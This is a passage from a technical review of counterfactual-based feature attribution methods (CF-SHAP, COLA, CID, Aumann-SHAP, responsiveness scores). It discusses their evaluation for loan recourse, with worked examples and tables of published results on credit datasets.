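where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the share of people for whom A is cheaper minus the share for whom it is dearer. Infinite costs cause no trouble. If only A fails, A loses, and if both fail, they tie. Method B is usually ordinary SHAP, with the general population as background.

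In the follow-up paper, Albini and colleagues describe the measure as how often a method outperforms SHAP. Readers need to know whether such a figure subtracts the losses, because 55 wins and 45 losses in 100 comparisons could be reported as either 55% or 10%.

$W$ doesn't depend on how much the cost differs for each person. If A lowers the cost by 0.001 for 60% of people and raises it by 0.30 for the other 40%, $W$ is +20 percentage points, even though A's average cost is about 0.12 higher. A complete failure also counts the same as a loss of 0.001.

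The score also doesn't show how many comparisons were ties. A score of +10 points could mean 55% wins and 45% losses, or 10% wins and 90% ties. Ties are common when $k$ is small, because two methods often agree on the top feature, and with tree models, where different lists can lead to the same cut-off. The analyst should set a tolerance, such as 0.001, so that rounding errors don't count as wins.

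People for whom both methods fail count as ties, so $W$ doesn't measure how common these failures are. It can be the same whether both methods fail for 5% of people or for half.

Comparing each method with SHAP doesn't necessarily show how the other methods compare with each other, either. Take three people whose costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under method A, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 under B, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 under C. A has a lower cost than B for two of the three people, B has a lower cost than C for two, and C has a lower cost than A for two. An analyst who wants to know whether A beats C has to compare them directly.

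### How precise the comparison is

Each person contributes +1, 0 or −1 to $W$. Let $p$ be the share of wins and $l$ the share of losses, so that $W = p - l$. The square of a contribution is 1 unless the person is a tie, so its mean is $p + l$. The variance of one contribution is therefore $p + l - W^2$, which can't exceed 1. For $n$ independently sampled people, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(W) = \sqrt{\frac{p + l - W^2}{n}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

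With 4,000 people, the bound is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends at most about 3.1 points either way. With 50 people, the bound is 14 points, and only a very large difference would be detectable.

Suppose 1,900 of 4,000 people do better with A, 1,300 do better with B, and 800 do equally well with both. Then $W$ is 15 points, its standard error is 1.4 points, and the 95% interval is about 12.3 to 17.7 points.

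This interval accounts only for which people happen to be in the test data. It treats the model, the background data and the random effort as fixed, so the analyst should also repeat the comparison with different random seeds and, if possible, with retrained models. HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset in the follow-up paper, has 2,962 people in its test set. Even if the model refused all of them, the bound would still be 1.8 points.

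The costs are paired, so the intervals should account for the pairing. A bootstrap does this if it resamples people with replacement and keeps all of each person's costs together. The same resamples give intervals for $W$, the failure rates and medians. Comparing a separate interval for each method would ignore the pairing and usually make the difference look less certain than it is.

Alongside $W$, the analyst should report the shares of wins, losses and ties, and the number of people for whom both methods succeed, only A does, only B does, or neither does. Each method's median cost is also useful. If failures are counted as infinite, the median is finite as long as more than half of the people succeed. The median saving among people for whom both methods succeed would reveal a case like the one above, where most of the wins are tiny.

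### Conditions for a fair comparison

Every method should be tested on the same people and model, with the same cost function, $k$, constraints and step size. Three less obvious choices can also favour one method or make two methods harder to tell apart.

With the random action rule, each person needs one effort vector that all the methods share, with a number for each feature rather than each list position. For $k = 2$, the applicant's two lists contain the same features, so the methods should tie. If the vector gives income 0.9 and utilisation 0.1, both lists have a cost of 0.245. But if the program gives 0.9 to whichever feature is ranked first, most of the effort for the population list goes to utilisation, and its cost is 0.293. Drawing a separate vector for each method also breaks true ties, turning them into random wins and losses. If 60% of 4,000 people have true ties and $W$ is 10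 points, this raises the standard error from 1.0 to 1.6 points. The analyst can reduce the noise by using several effort vectors per person, but should average the results within each person first, because repeated draws don't increase the number of applicants.

The direction signs should come from the same source, because otherwise a win for CF-SHAP could be due to its individual signs. A control experiment can separate the effects of ranking and signs by scoring both rankings with both sets of signs:

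| | Individual signs | Global signs |
|---|---|---|
| CF-SHAP ranking | A | B |
| Population ranking | C | D |

Comparing A with C, or B with D, isolates the effect of the ranking. Comparing A with B, or C with D, isolates the effect of the signs, and comparing A with D mixes the two effects. In the follow-up paper, Albini and colleagues write that they move the top features in the most promising direction "according to counterfactuals", which suggests that every method there had the same signs.

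The cost function can also favour a method. The follow-up paper chooses CF-SHAP's background from a random sample of 10,000 training points by L1 distance in quantiles, which is also the paper's main cost function. CF-SHAP therefore compares each person with people who are close by the same measure that the score uses. This is legitimate, because the aim is to find low-cost changes, but it is a good reason to repeat the comparison with a cost function on another scale.

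A baseline that ranks features at random shows how much the ranking contributes. It should use the same signs and $k$ as the methods being compared. Under proportional effort it also needs attribution sizes, which the analyst can get by shuffling a method's attributions among the features. For the loan applicant, the average cost with a random top feature is 0.38, compared with 0.24 for CF-SHAP and 0.30 for the population list. With $k = 2$ and equal effort, the average cost is 0.337 for the baseline and 0.267 for both lists. With $k = 3$, the cost is 0.327 for the baseline and both lists, because every list contains all three features.

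The baseline also shows why $W$ should not be reported alone. With $k = 1$, the population list's top feature, utilisation, beats account age, loses to income and ties with itself. Against random ranking, the list therefore has an expected $W$ of 0, even though it lowers the average cost by 0.08.

### Companion measures

A list can score well on counterfactual-ability even if it leads to a profile no real person could have, or if it works only by luck. Several other measures can reveal these problems.

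| Measure | What it measures | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Mean distance from the induced counterfactual to the five nearest data points | A low-cost change that leads to an unusual or impossible profile |
| Necessity of the top $k$ | How often changing only the listed features can reverse the decision | A list of features that can't change the outcome |
| Sufficiency of the top $k$ | How often the refusal stands when only the unlisted features can change | A list that leaves out other ways to approval |
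| Fidelity error | Gap between the change in one feature that an explanation predicts and the change that is really needed | Advice that stops short of approval |
| Features changed | Number of features that differ between the person and the induced counterfactual | Advice that involves too many separate changes |

For plausibility, the formula is

$$P(x') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \lVert x' - z^{(j)} \rVert,$$

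where $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(5)}$ are the training points nearest to the induced counterfactual $x'$, and lower values are better. It only makes sense next to a cost. On their credit data with a linear model, Ahmed and colleagues found that a method called CFVAE had the lowest value of any method, 0.026, but it changed almost 13 of 20 features and moved people about 17 times as far as the method of Wachter and colleagues. The nearest points may also belong to people whom the model refused, so a low value doesn't show that anyone like $x'$ has ever got a loan. People without an induced counterfactual have no plausibility at all, and the analyst has to report how many there are.

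Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define necessity and sufficiency with a program that generates counterfactuals. Let $V_S$ be the share of requested counterfactuals that the program finds when it may change only the features in $S$. With $T$ for the top $k$ and $N$ for all features,

$$\text{necessity} = V_T, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = V_N - V_{N \setminus T}.$$

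"Necessary" and "sufficient" describe how a feature's current value relates to the refusal, not to its reversal. The value was necessary if changing it can reverse the refusal, and sufficient if the refusal stands however the other features change.

For the loan applicant, income has a necessity of 1, since a raise alone is enough, and a sufficiency of 0, since cutting utilisation also works. At the lender that requires both an income of £40,000 and a utilisation of 50% or less, income has a necessity of 0, since a raise alone doesn't help, and a sufficiency of 1, since no other change helps while income stays at £30,000.

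The follow-up paper instead defines sufficiency as the share of counterfactuals that fail, without using $V_N$ as a benchmark. Suppose a generator finds 80% of the requested counterfactuals when it may change any feature and 70% when the top $k$ are fixed. Sufficiency is then 10% by the definition of Mothilal and colleagues and 30% by the later one. The scores also depend on how many counterfactuals are requested. Mothilal and colleagues request up to eight per person and count only distinct ones. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so its necessity can't exceed one in eight when they request eight. Requesting one per person avoids this limit.

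Necessity does not depend on cost or direction signs, so it is useful for diagnosis. If changing the top $k$ features can reverse most decisions but few people succeed on the half-line, the list probably has the right features but the wrong signs or a poor division of effort among them.

White and d'Avila Garcez's fidelity error applies to explanations that predict how far a feature has to move. In their example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. Their explanation, a regression equation fitted around the patient, predicted that changing standardised glucose by −0.512 would lower the probability to 0.5. The change needed was −0.557, so the error was 0.045. They also report the share of errors below a tolerance, such as 0.25, and count only changes that stay within the range of the training data. The error is an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish falling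 short from going too far. For recourse, it is better to keep the sign, because when the prediction falls short, as it does here, a patient who followed it exactly would still get the same diagnosis.

Shapley values can provide such predictions in a linear model if the person also knows the background mean, although White and d'Avila Garcez argue that they can't. The applicant's attribution for income is 0.10 and the gap to the mean is 0.20, so the slope is 0.5 and the predicted change is 0.12/0.5 = 0.24, which is exactly right. With the lender that prefers a utilisation between 20% and 40%, the same calculation for the applicant at 80% gives a slope of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 and a predicted cut of 44.4 points, although 40 would be enough. Refusal letters seldom include the background mean, so this test applies to the numbers behind the letter more than to what the applicant sees.

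Counting changed features is simple, but it requires a minimum size for what counts as a change. Without one, the nearest approved point by raw Euclidean distance in the loan example counts as changing three features, even though one of the changes is a raise of a penny a year.

### The public code

The code for the 2022 paper is in two repositories. The first, `cf-shap`, is a Python package that computes and evaluates the explanations. Albini and colleagues released it under the Apache 2.0 licence in July 2022 and, according to GitHub, last updated it on July 6, 2023. They tested it with Python 3.6 and 3.8, and it requires `shap` 0.39.0 or later.

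The other repository, `cf-shap-facct22`, contains the experiments. Its scripts prepare the data, train the models, compute the explanations and run the tests of counterfactual-ability and plausibility, and its notebooks produce the plots and tables. The LendingClub and HELOC data come from Kaggle, which requires an account. The scripts automatically download a third dataset, on wine quality. Albini and colleagues ran everything with Python 3.6 on Ubuntu 16.04 and warn that the repository is "not actively maintained".

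Anyone using the package today might do better to start from the follow-up paper's newer set-up, which used `cfshap` 0.0.2, Python 3.8.13, `shap` 0.39.0, `scikit-learn` 1.1.1 and `xgboost` 1.5.1. Before running it on real data, they should check that it reproduces the loan applicant's costs for both lists. An infinite cost for the CF-SHAP list at $k = 1$ would suggest that the sign error in the printed formula is the cause.

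## What the published comparisons found

The published experiments simulate people who follow the half-line rules. When these people act on two or more features, CF-SHAP beats ordinary SHAP more often than it loses. When they act only on the top feature, CF-SHAP loses on one of the two credit datasets and roughly ties on the other. CF-SHAP also had its own direction signs, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage comes from better rankings.

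### The 2022 experiment

Albini and colleagues trained an XGBoost model, a large ensemble of decision trees, on each of three public datasets. Two of them, HELOC and Lending Club, contain credit data. The third contains chemical measurements of wines. It tests the method's arithmetic more than its usefulness for recourse, because it includes no people who could act on an explanation.

| Dataset | Features | Training cases | Test cases | ROC-AUC | Recall | Accuracy |
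|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 6,909 | 2,962 | 79.6% | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Lending Club | 20 | 961,326 | 411,998 | 69.6% | 79.8% | 56.0% |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 3,428 | 1,470 | 83.2% | 80.7% | 78.2% |

ROC-AUC is the chance that the model gives a random bad case a higher risk score than a random good one, and recall is the share of bad cases that it refuses. The Lending Club model isn't very good. It refuses 79.8% of bad borrowers, but its overall accuracy is only 56.0%. Accuracy is the average of its success rates on bad and good borrowers, weighted by their numbers, so it must get fewer than 56% of the good ones right and refuse more than 44% of them.

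Part of the reason is the threshold, which Albini and colleagues say they chose to maximise the sum of the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Refusing everyone would maximise that sum, so they presumably maximised the difference. Maximising the difference gives equal weight to wrongly refusing 1% of good borrowers and accepting 1% of bad ones.

They then took 4,000 refused cases at random from each test set, or all the refused cases if there were fewer. The HELOC and wine test sets have fewer than 4,000 cases in total, so those two comparisons are smaller.

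CF-SHAP, with its usual background of 100 nearby counterfactuals, was compared with SHAP using three fixed backgrounds: the whole training set, the training points with the favourable label, and the training points with a favourable prediction. SHAP did best with the last of these, and the table gives CF-SHAP's wins minus losses against that version, in percentage points. In the main experiment, people divided their effort at random and the cost was L1 quantile shift.

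| Dataset | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Wine Quality | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

Albini and colleagues say that CF-SHAP beats the baselines on all three datasets, but their appendix table contradicts this for $k = 1$. The HELOC figure of −1.0 is small enough to be chance. The Lending Club figure of −7.8 is not, because with 4,000 people the standard error is at most 1.6 points, which puts the figure almost five standard errors below zero. Albini and colleagues also conclude that CF-SHAP is good at finding the single most important feature to change, but the table doesn't support this on credit data.

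They observe that the advantage seems to grow with $k$. This holds on Lending Club and, less steadily, on HELOC, but on the wine data the advantage peaks at $k = 2$ and then shrinks.

For a US refusal letter, which conventionally gives four reasons, the relevant figures are modest, at 5.1 and 9.8 points. If there were no ties, a lead of 5.1 points would mean that CF-SHAP did better for about 52.6% of people and worse for 47.4%. The figures also don't measure how much effort CF-SHAP saves the people for whom it does better.

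### How many neighbours to compare with

The 100 neighbours were a choice made for fairness, since the SHAP software samples 100 background points by default. Albini and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours, $K$ (not to be confused with $k$, the number of listed features), from 1 to 1,000. Here are some of the results against the same competitor:

| Dataset | Listed features | $K=1$ | $K=10$ | $K=100$ | $K=1{,}000$ |
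|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1 | −8.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| HELOC | 3 | −18.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| HELOC | 5 | −31.7 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Lending Club | 1 | −28.0 | −14.0 | −7.8 | −1.2 |
| Lending Club | 3 | −5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Lending Club | 5 | 8.0 | 21.6 | 17.1 | 7.7 |
| Wine Quality | 1 | −0.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| Wine Quality | 3 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 15.2 | −26.6 |
| Wine Quality | 5 | 8.5 | 19.1 | 9.7 | −37.0 |

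Using a single neighbour is usually a bad idea. If the applicant and the neighbour have the same value for a feature, its attribution is zero and it disappears from the list, however strongly it affects the model's output. The direction signs also depend entirely on that neighbour's peculiarities.

Ten neighbours did better than 100 in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and $k$. They were also faster, taking 0.19 milliseconds per explanation on HELOC, compared with 0.65 for 100. So the main experiment probably understates how well CF-SHAP can do with a well-chosen $K$, although anyone tuning $K$ should use different people from those in the final comparison.

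With 1,000 neighbours, the background is no longer very specific to the applicant, and most of CF-SHAP's advantage disappears. Albini and colleagues expected this, because CF-SHAP is meant to compare people with others like them. But in the Lending Club results for $k = 1$, CF-SHAP loses by 28.0 points with one neighbour and by only 1.2 with 1,000, so its top feature gets worse as the comparison group becomes more like the applicant. One possible reason is that reversing a decision through a single feature can require a large change, which takes the person well outside the range of their nearest accepted neighbours. The differences between the person and those neighbours may then be a poor guide to which feature to change.

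### Rankings or signs?

CF-SHAP's individual signs may explain part of its lead, because all the baselines had only global signs, which Albini and colleagues added to make the comparison fair. This is a reasonable way to compare methods as a whole, with rankings and signs together, but it doesn't show whether counterfactual backgrounds produce better rankings.

The wine results suggest that the signs matter a great deal. As $K$ grows, CF-SHAP's background approaches the competitor's, which is the full set of training points with a favourable prediction. Once the two are the same, the rankings should match, apart from the noise in the competitor's sample of 100 points. Each person has the same random effort vector under both methods, so any remaining systematic difference would come from the signs.

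On the wine data, 1,000 neighbours are at least 29% of the training set, and a larger share of the points with a favourable prediction. If the signs made no difference, the score should approach zero, but CF-SHAP loses by 37.0 points at $k = 5$. The rankings probably don't explain this, since the background of 1,000 neighbours lies between one that does well ($K = 100$) and the competitor's own. It seems more likely that many individual signs were wrong. When the model isn't linear, the average of a large and varied group can easily lie in an unhelpful direction.

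The signs may still have helped at $K = 100$, where the neighbours are much closer, and on Lending Club they may even account for most of the lead. The published figures don't settle this, but scoring both rankings with both sets of signs would, and it requires no new models or data.

The paper's robustness checks don't help with this question, because CF-SHAP had individual signs and the baselines had global ones in every check. Albini and colleagues repeated the comparison with proportional effort and with the L2 norm, in all four combinations, and found similar results. Moving the 100 neighbours onto the decision boundary before using them as the background also made very little difference.

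All the cost functions use quantiles, and so does the distance that selects the neighbours, which may give CF-SHAP an advantage over a fixed background. CF-SHAP would probably keep some of its lead under a different cost function, because people who are close in rank are often close in other ways, but the paper doesn't test this.

CF-SHAP also scored better on plausibility, meaning how close the induced counterfactual is to its five nearest data points, on all three datasets and under every combination of rule and norm. This is only partly independent evidence, because finding smaller changes itself gives a method an advantage in plausibility. A person's current profile is real, so someone who moves less from it will tend to end up nearer to other real profiles.

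Albini and colleagues tested only tree ensembles, because these perform well on tabular data and an efficient algorithm can compute their Shapley values exactly. They list neural networks as future work. No people took part in the experiment, so the results depend on how well the half-line rules describe what people do.

### Counting how often features change

A simpler way to get an attribution from a set of counterfactuals is to count how often each feature changes. If eight out of ten counterfactuals have a different income, income gets a score of 0.8. In their 2023 follow-up, Albini and colleagues compared this method with several versions of CF-SHAP, using XGBoost models on the HELOC, Lending Club and Adult datasets.

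Counting can mislead because a counterfactual can include changes that do nothing. Suppose a lender will approve an applicant only if feature 1 changes together with either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4. A counterfactual could change all four of these and feature 5, which the model ignores.

- Feature 1 is *necessary*. If the applicant leaves it alone, the counterfactual fails.
- Features 2, 3 and 4 each belong to a *sufficient* set. The applicant can leave out any one of them, but not feature 2 and feature 3 together, for example.
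- Feature 5 is *spurious*. Leaving it out never makes a difference.

Counting gives each of the five features an importance of 1/5, after rescaling the total to 1. Their Shapley values differ. The first four features can change one at a time in 24 equally likely orders. Feature 1 tips the decision in 14 of these orders, feature 2 in six, and features 3 and 4 in two each. Their shares are therefore 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and feature 5 gets 0.

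(The formula printed in the paper makes the refusal, not the approval, depend on this combination. Changing feature 1 alone would then be enough, and it wouldn't be necessary in the paper's sense. The Shapley values are the same either way, because swapping the roles of the present and absent features doesn't affect them.)

The paper's main theorem is that the two approaches give identical attributions under three conditions. The Shapley version must use the decision $F$ instead of the continuous output $f$, the counting version must divide a total of 1 among the features that change in each counterfactual, and every change in every counterfactual must be necessary. With $c$ necessary changes, the decision flips only when the last one is made. Each feature is equally likely to be last, so each gets $1/c$.

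Albini and colleagues wrote a program to remove unnecessary changes from the counterfactuals. It searches through the subsets of changes and keeps the least demanding one in which every change is necessary. They then compared the feature rankings before and after the removal for 1,000 cases, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The removal altered the counting rankings more than the Shapley rankings, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.77 for counting and 0.43 to 0.84 for Shapley values.

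This makes sense because the counterfactuals, as in 2022, were other people in the training data. Two real people usually differ at least slightly on most features, so counting those differences reveals little about which ones affect the model's decision.

The counterfactual-ability results fit this pattern. The Shapley variants scored similarly whether they used $F$ or $f$, and whether or not the counterfactuals contained unnecessary changes. The counting methods differed substantially, and Albini and colleagues warn against counting without first removing unnecessary changes. They attribute the one notable difference among the Shapley variants, in plausibility on Lending Club, to the sparser counterfactuals being less realistic.

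The Shapley variants scored very similarly even though their rankings sometimes had a correlation of only 0.43, which is slightly worrying. They probably agreed about the features that mattered for the score. Consistent with this, Albini and colleagues found more agreement among the top three features than among the top ten. Still, two methods with the same score may give the same applicant different advice, and an average over many people won't reveal it.

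This experiment may be a cleaner test of rankings than the 2022 one, because every method in it apparently had the same signs. But its discussion focuses on the differences between the variants rather than on how much CF-SHAP outperformed ordinary SHAP.

### COLA: fewer changes for the same effect

Both papers by Albini and colleagues score attributions by an action cost. Later work on counterfactual attributions has mostly used other measures. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024), for example, counts the features that have to change, without assigning a cost to the changes. The final version appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

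Their method, COLA, starts with a group of people and a set of counterfactuals from any existing generator. The generator may not say which counterfactual belongs to whom, so COLA first matches them by optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total squared distance:

$$p^{*} = \underset{p}{\arg\min} \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - r_j \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is a person, $r_j$ is a counterfactual, and $p_{ij}$ is how much of the matching goes to that pair. The total for each person and each counterfactual is fixed, so people can't all be matched to the same convenient counterfactual.

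For example, take two applicants whose incomes are at quantiles 0.3 and 0.6, and two counterfactuals at 0.5 and 0.8. Matching them in order gives a total squared distance of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, while swapping them gives 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, so optimal transport matches them in order. Without matching, both applicants would be compared with the average counterfactual, 0.65. The second applicant would then appear only 0.05 short, although their matched counterfactual is 0.20 away.

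COLA then computes Shapley values for each person, using their matched counterfactuals as the background, a method You et al. call p-SHAP. COLA uses the absolute values as probabilities for choosing which entries to change, up to a fixed number for the whole group. Each chosen entry takes its value from the matched counterfactual, and the rest stay the same.

COLA takes the size and direction of each change from a counterfactual instead of moving the person along a half-line, so it doesn't need signs to indicate direction. Because it uses absolute values, it can also change features that currently help the person.

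You et al. tested COLA with four datasets, five counterfactual generators and 12 types of model. The next table gives the average number of features that had to change to achieve 80% of the original counterfactuals' effect and, for p-SHAP, also 100%. The effect is the share of the gap between the group's current and target outputs that the changes close. The figures for each dataset come from 100 runs of each of four randomly chosen combinations of generator and model. A dash means the method didn't reach the target.

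| Dataset (features) | Training-set background, optimal matching | Counterfactual background, no matching | Counterfactual background, random matching | p-SHAP | p-SHAP, 100% effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (9) | 5.29 | – | – | 1.70 | 3.13 |
| Hotel Bookings (29) | 8.55 | 7.01 | 10.63 | 2.50 | 4.44 |
| COMPAS (15) | – | 2.80 | 2.58 | 1.25 | 2.45 |
| HELOC (23) | – | – | 2.73 | 2.35 | 7.745 |

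p-SHAP was the only method to reach 100% on any dataset. It did so with 26% to 45% of the changes in the original counterfactuals. Those counterfactuals altered about seven of the nine features on German Credit and about 17 of the 23 on HELOC.

The most informative comparison is between p-SHAP and the training-set background with optimal matching. Both take their new values from the same matched counterfactuals and differ only in the background used for the Shapley values. On German Credit, p-SHAP's counterfactual background cuts the number of changes from 5.29 to 1.70. This is good evidence that counterfactual backgrounds pick out more useful features. Because the comparison doesn't involve direction signs, it also fills some of the gap left by the 2022 experiment.

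The two columns without a proper matching are less informative about CF-SHAP as Albini and colleagues define it. Their version compares each person with their own nearest counterfactuals, so a random person's counterfactual isn't a fair substitute. In a smaller test on German Credit, You and colleagues include an exact match between people and their own counterfactuals for the generators that provide one. There, p-SHAP sometimes did better than the exact match, but by much less than in the table. The exact match came close to the best possible result, which they found by integer programming, when the generator was DiCE, but a gap remained with nearest neighbours.

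Counterfactuals with the same number of changes can require different amounts of effort. For the loan applicant with the £30,000 income, a £12,000 raise and a twelve-year wait each count as one change, although their L1 quantile shifts are 0.24 and 0.60. You et al. prove that the refined counterfactual is never further from the person than the matched one it came from. This follows almost immediately from the method, because each feature either keeps its original value or takes the matched one. The proof doesn't show that the chosen changes take little effort compared with the alternatives.

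They acknowledge some of these limits in their ethics statement, writing that needing fewer changes doesn't make those changes feasible and that the attributions aren't causal. They recommend that experts in the field set constraints before anyone applies the method to uses such as lending.

### Two other uses of counterfactuals

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, compare successful counterfactuals with failed ones. For each person, they generate 50 altered inputs that reverse the decision and 50 that don't. They estimate how the values of each feature are distributed in the two groups, as densities $p$ and $q$, and score the feature by how little these overlap:

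$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}.$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In one of their examples, $p$ is spread evenly from 0 to 2, while $q$ has 95% of its weight spread evenly over the same range and the other 5% between 2 and 5. The score is 1 − 0.95/1.05 = 0.095, so the feature hardly matters. If nearly all the successful versions of an applicant had high incomes and nearly all the failed ones had low incomes, income would score close to 1.

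The method was tested with a logistic regression on diabetes data and a random forest on heart disease data. Its top four features often differed from those of established methods. On the heart disease data, it shared about a third of them with SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around the person) and DiCE's importance scores, while those three shared 53% to 71% with one another.

Conti and colleagues judged the lists by replacing the top features with their average values, one after another, and recording how far the model's probability for its original prediction fell. On the diabetes data, the average fall was 0.54 for CID and 0.13 for SHAP. On the heart data, CID and LIME were nearly equal, at 1.80 and 1.82. The heart figures can't be right as printed, because an average difference between probabilities can't exceed 1. Perhaps the program summed the differences without dividing by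 their number, which wouldn't change the order of the methods.

This test resembles Chen and colleagues' test on LendingClub data and has the same limitation for recourse. It includes no action cost, and it moves every feature to the average whether or not the person could make that change. CID scores also have no direction, so an analyst who wanted to measure the scores' counterfactual-ability would need to get the signs from another source.

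Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, take one person and one counterfactual and measure how much each change contributed to the difference in the model's score. They focus on interactions, where two changes together have an effect that neither has alone. The usual Shapley calculation divides this joint effect equally between the two features. Aumann-SHAP breaks each change into small steps and assigns the credit to whichever feature's steps increase the joint effect.

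Suppose the joint effect is $x_1 x_2^2$ and both features go from 0 to 1. The total is 1, and an equal split gives each feature 1/2. If the steps are very small, the shares become

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \frac{1}{3} \quad \text{for } x_1, \qquad \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \frac{2}{3} \quad \text{for } x_2,$$

because the effect is more sensitive to $x_2$ for most of the way.

On German Credit, this changed the order of the features in 12.3% of cases. That is enough to matter for a short list of reasons, but it doesn't show that the new order helps anyone get a loan with less effort. The closest thing to a test of acting on the attributions uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Editing features in the order given by game-theoretic attributions reached a target confidence with 3.5 times fewer edits than editing them in order of the size of the change. Like COLA's evaluation, this test counts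 edits, and it compares the attributions with a simple ordering, not the equal split.

Dividing the credit differently among the features does not change the cost for an applicant who makes every change in the counterfactual. It could change the cost for someone who sees only the top few features and acts on those, and counterfactual-ability measures that case.

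## When the listed features cannot reverse the decision

An attribution method can beat another without helping many people. Suppose an analyst compares two methods on 1,000 refused loan applicants and allows only changes that people can make. For 900 of them (90%), changing the features that either method lists can't get them the loan. Among the other 100, method A leads to easier changes for 80 and method B for 20. Method A therefore wins four out of five comparisons that aren't ties, and its wins minus losses put it 6 percentage points ahead across all 1,000 applicants.

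Unless the analyst limits the changes to ones the applicant can make, a list of features they can't change doesn't count as a failure. One list might start with the applicant's age and another with their number of past defaults. If the model would approve the applicant at 20 percentiles younger, or with a default count 30 percentiles lower, the lists score −0.20 and −0.30, respectively. The list that starts with age gets the better score, although the applicant can't get younger. The action rules in the published CF-SHAP comparisons allowed changes like these. The HELOC dataset, for example, contains records of past late payments, which Cheon and colleagues treat as impossible to change.

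### The share of changes that succeed

The responsiveness score, which Cheon and colleagues propose instead, measures whether a feature can help at all. For a person $x$ and a feature $j$, the share of permitted changes that succeed is

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{|\{x' \in R_j(x) : F(x') = 0\}|}{|R_j(x)|}.$$

If the reachable set $R_j(x)$ is empty because the person can't change the feature, the score is 0. For a continuous feature, the score is the probability that a change drawn uniformly at random from the permitted range reverses the decision.

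The 24-year-old borrower with three loans and no guarantor has these scores:

| Feature | Profiles the borrower can reach | Approved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | Two loans, one loan, no loans | Two loans, no loans | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | One guarantor | One guarantor | 1 |
| Age | None | None | 0 |

An explanation based on these scores would list the guarantor first and the loans second, and leave out age. The guarantor scores 1, which means every permitted change to it works, so the borrower needs no further detail. The loans score 2/3, and the borrower also needs to know how many to pay off, because paying off two of the three leads to another refusal.

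A feature's true responsiveness can be higher than its score, because the constraints exclude only indisputably impossible changes and a person may be unable to make some of the others. If this borrower can afford to pay off only one loan, the only profile they can reach has two loans. The model approves that profile, so the score rises from 2/3 to 1. Cheon and colleagues infer from the constraints that the score is an upper bound, but this doesn't always hold. A score of 0 is more dependable, because removing options can't create a successful one.

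### What the lists contained in three lending datasets

Cheon and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of three datasets: HELOC (5,842 people after cleaning), German Credit (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268). They replaced most of the numeric features with yes-or-no features, such as whether monthly income is at least 5,000, so that a program could list every permitted change. They then sorted the refused people by what it would take to get approved.

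| Dataset | Model | Test AUC | One feature is enough | Two or more needed | No way to get approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 0.788 | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 0.790 | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 0.785 | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 0.760 | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| German Credit | Random forest | 0.766 | 48.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
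| German Credit | XGBoost | 0.794 | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 0.844 | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.835 | 93.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 0.793 | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

On the HELOC dataset, 41.0% of the people refused by the logistic regression could get approved by changing a single feature. So even a perfect list of features to change one at a time would have helped fewer than half of those refused.

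The share of rejected applicants who have no way to get approved depends heavily on the model. It is 53.1% for XGBoost but only 22.2% for logistic regression. The three HELOC models are almost equally accurate, so a lender could switch between them with little loss.

Cheon and colleagues gave each refused person the four features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. They also tested an "action-aware" version of each method, which sets the attribution to zero for any feature that nobody can change before taking the top four. The table shows how often the list contained no responsive feature. The "unavoidable" column is the share of people for whom no single feature change could reverse the decision, so no method could score below it.

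| Dataset | Model | Unavoidable | LIME | SHAP | Action-aware LIME | Action-aware SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 59.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 68.3% | 86.5% | 78.2% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 74.7% | 93.2% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 25.8% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 59.4% | 65.1% |
| German Credit | Random forest | 52.0% | 100.0% | 89.1% | 76.6% | 64.6% |
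| German Credit | XGBoost | 31.8% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 27.6% | 65.5% | 46.8% | 56.0% | 33.1% |
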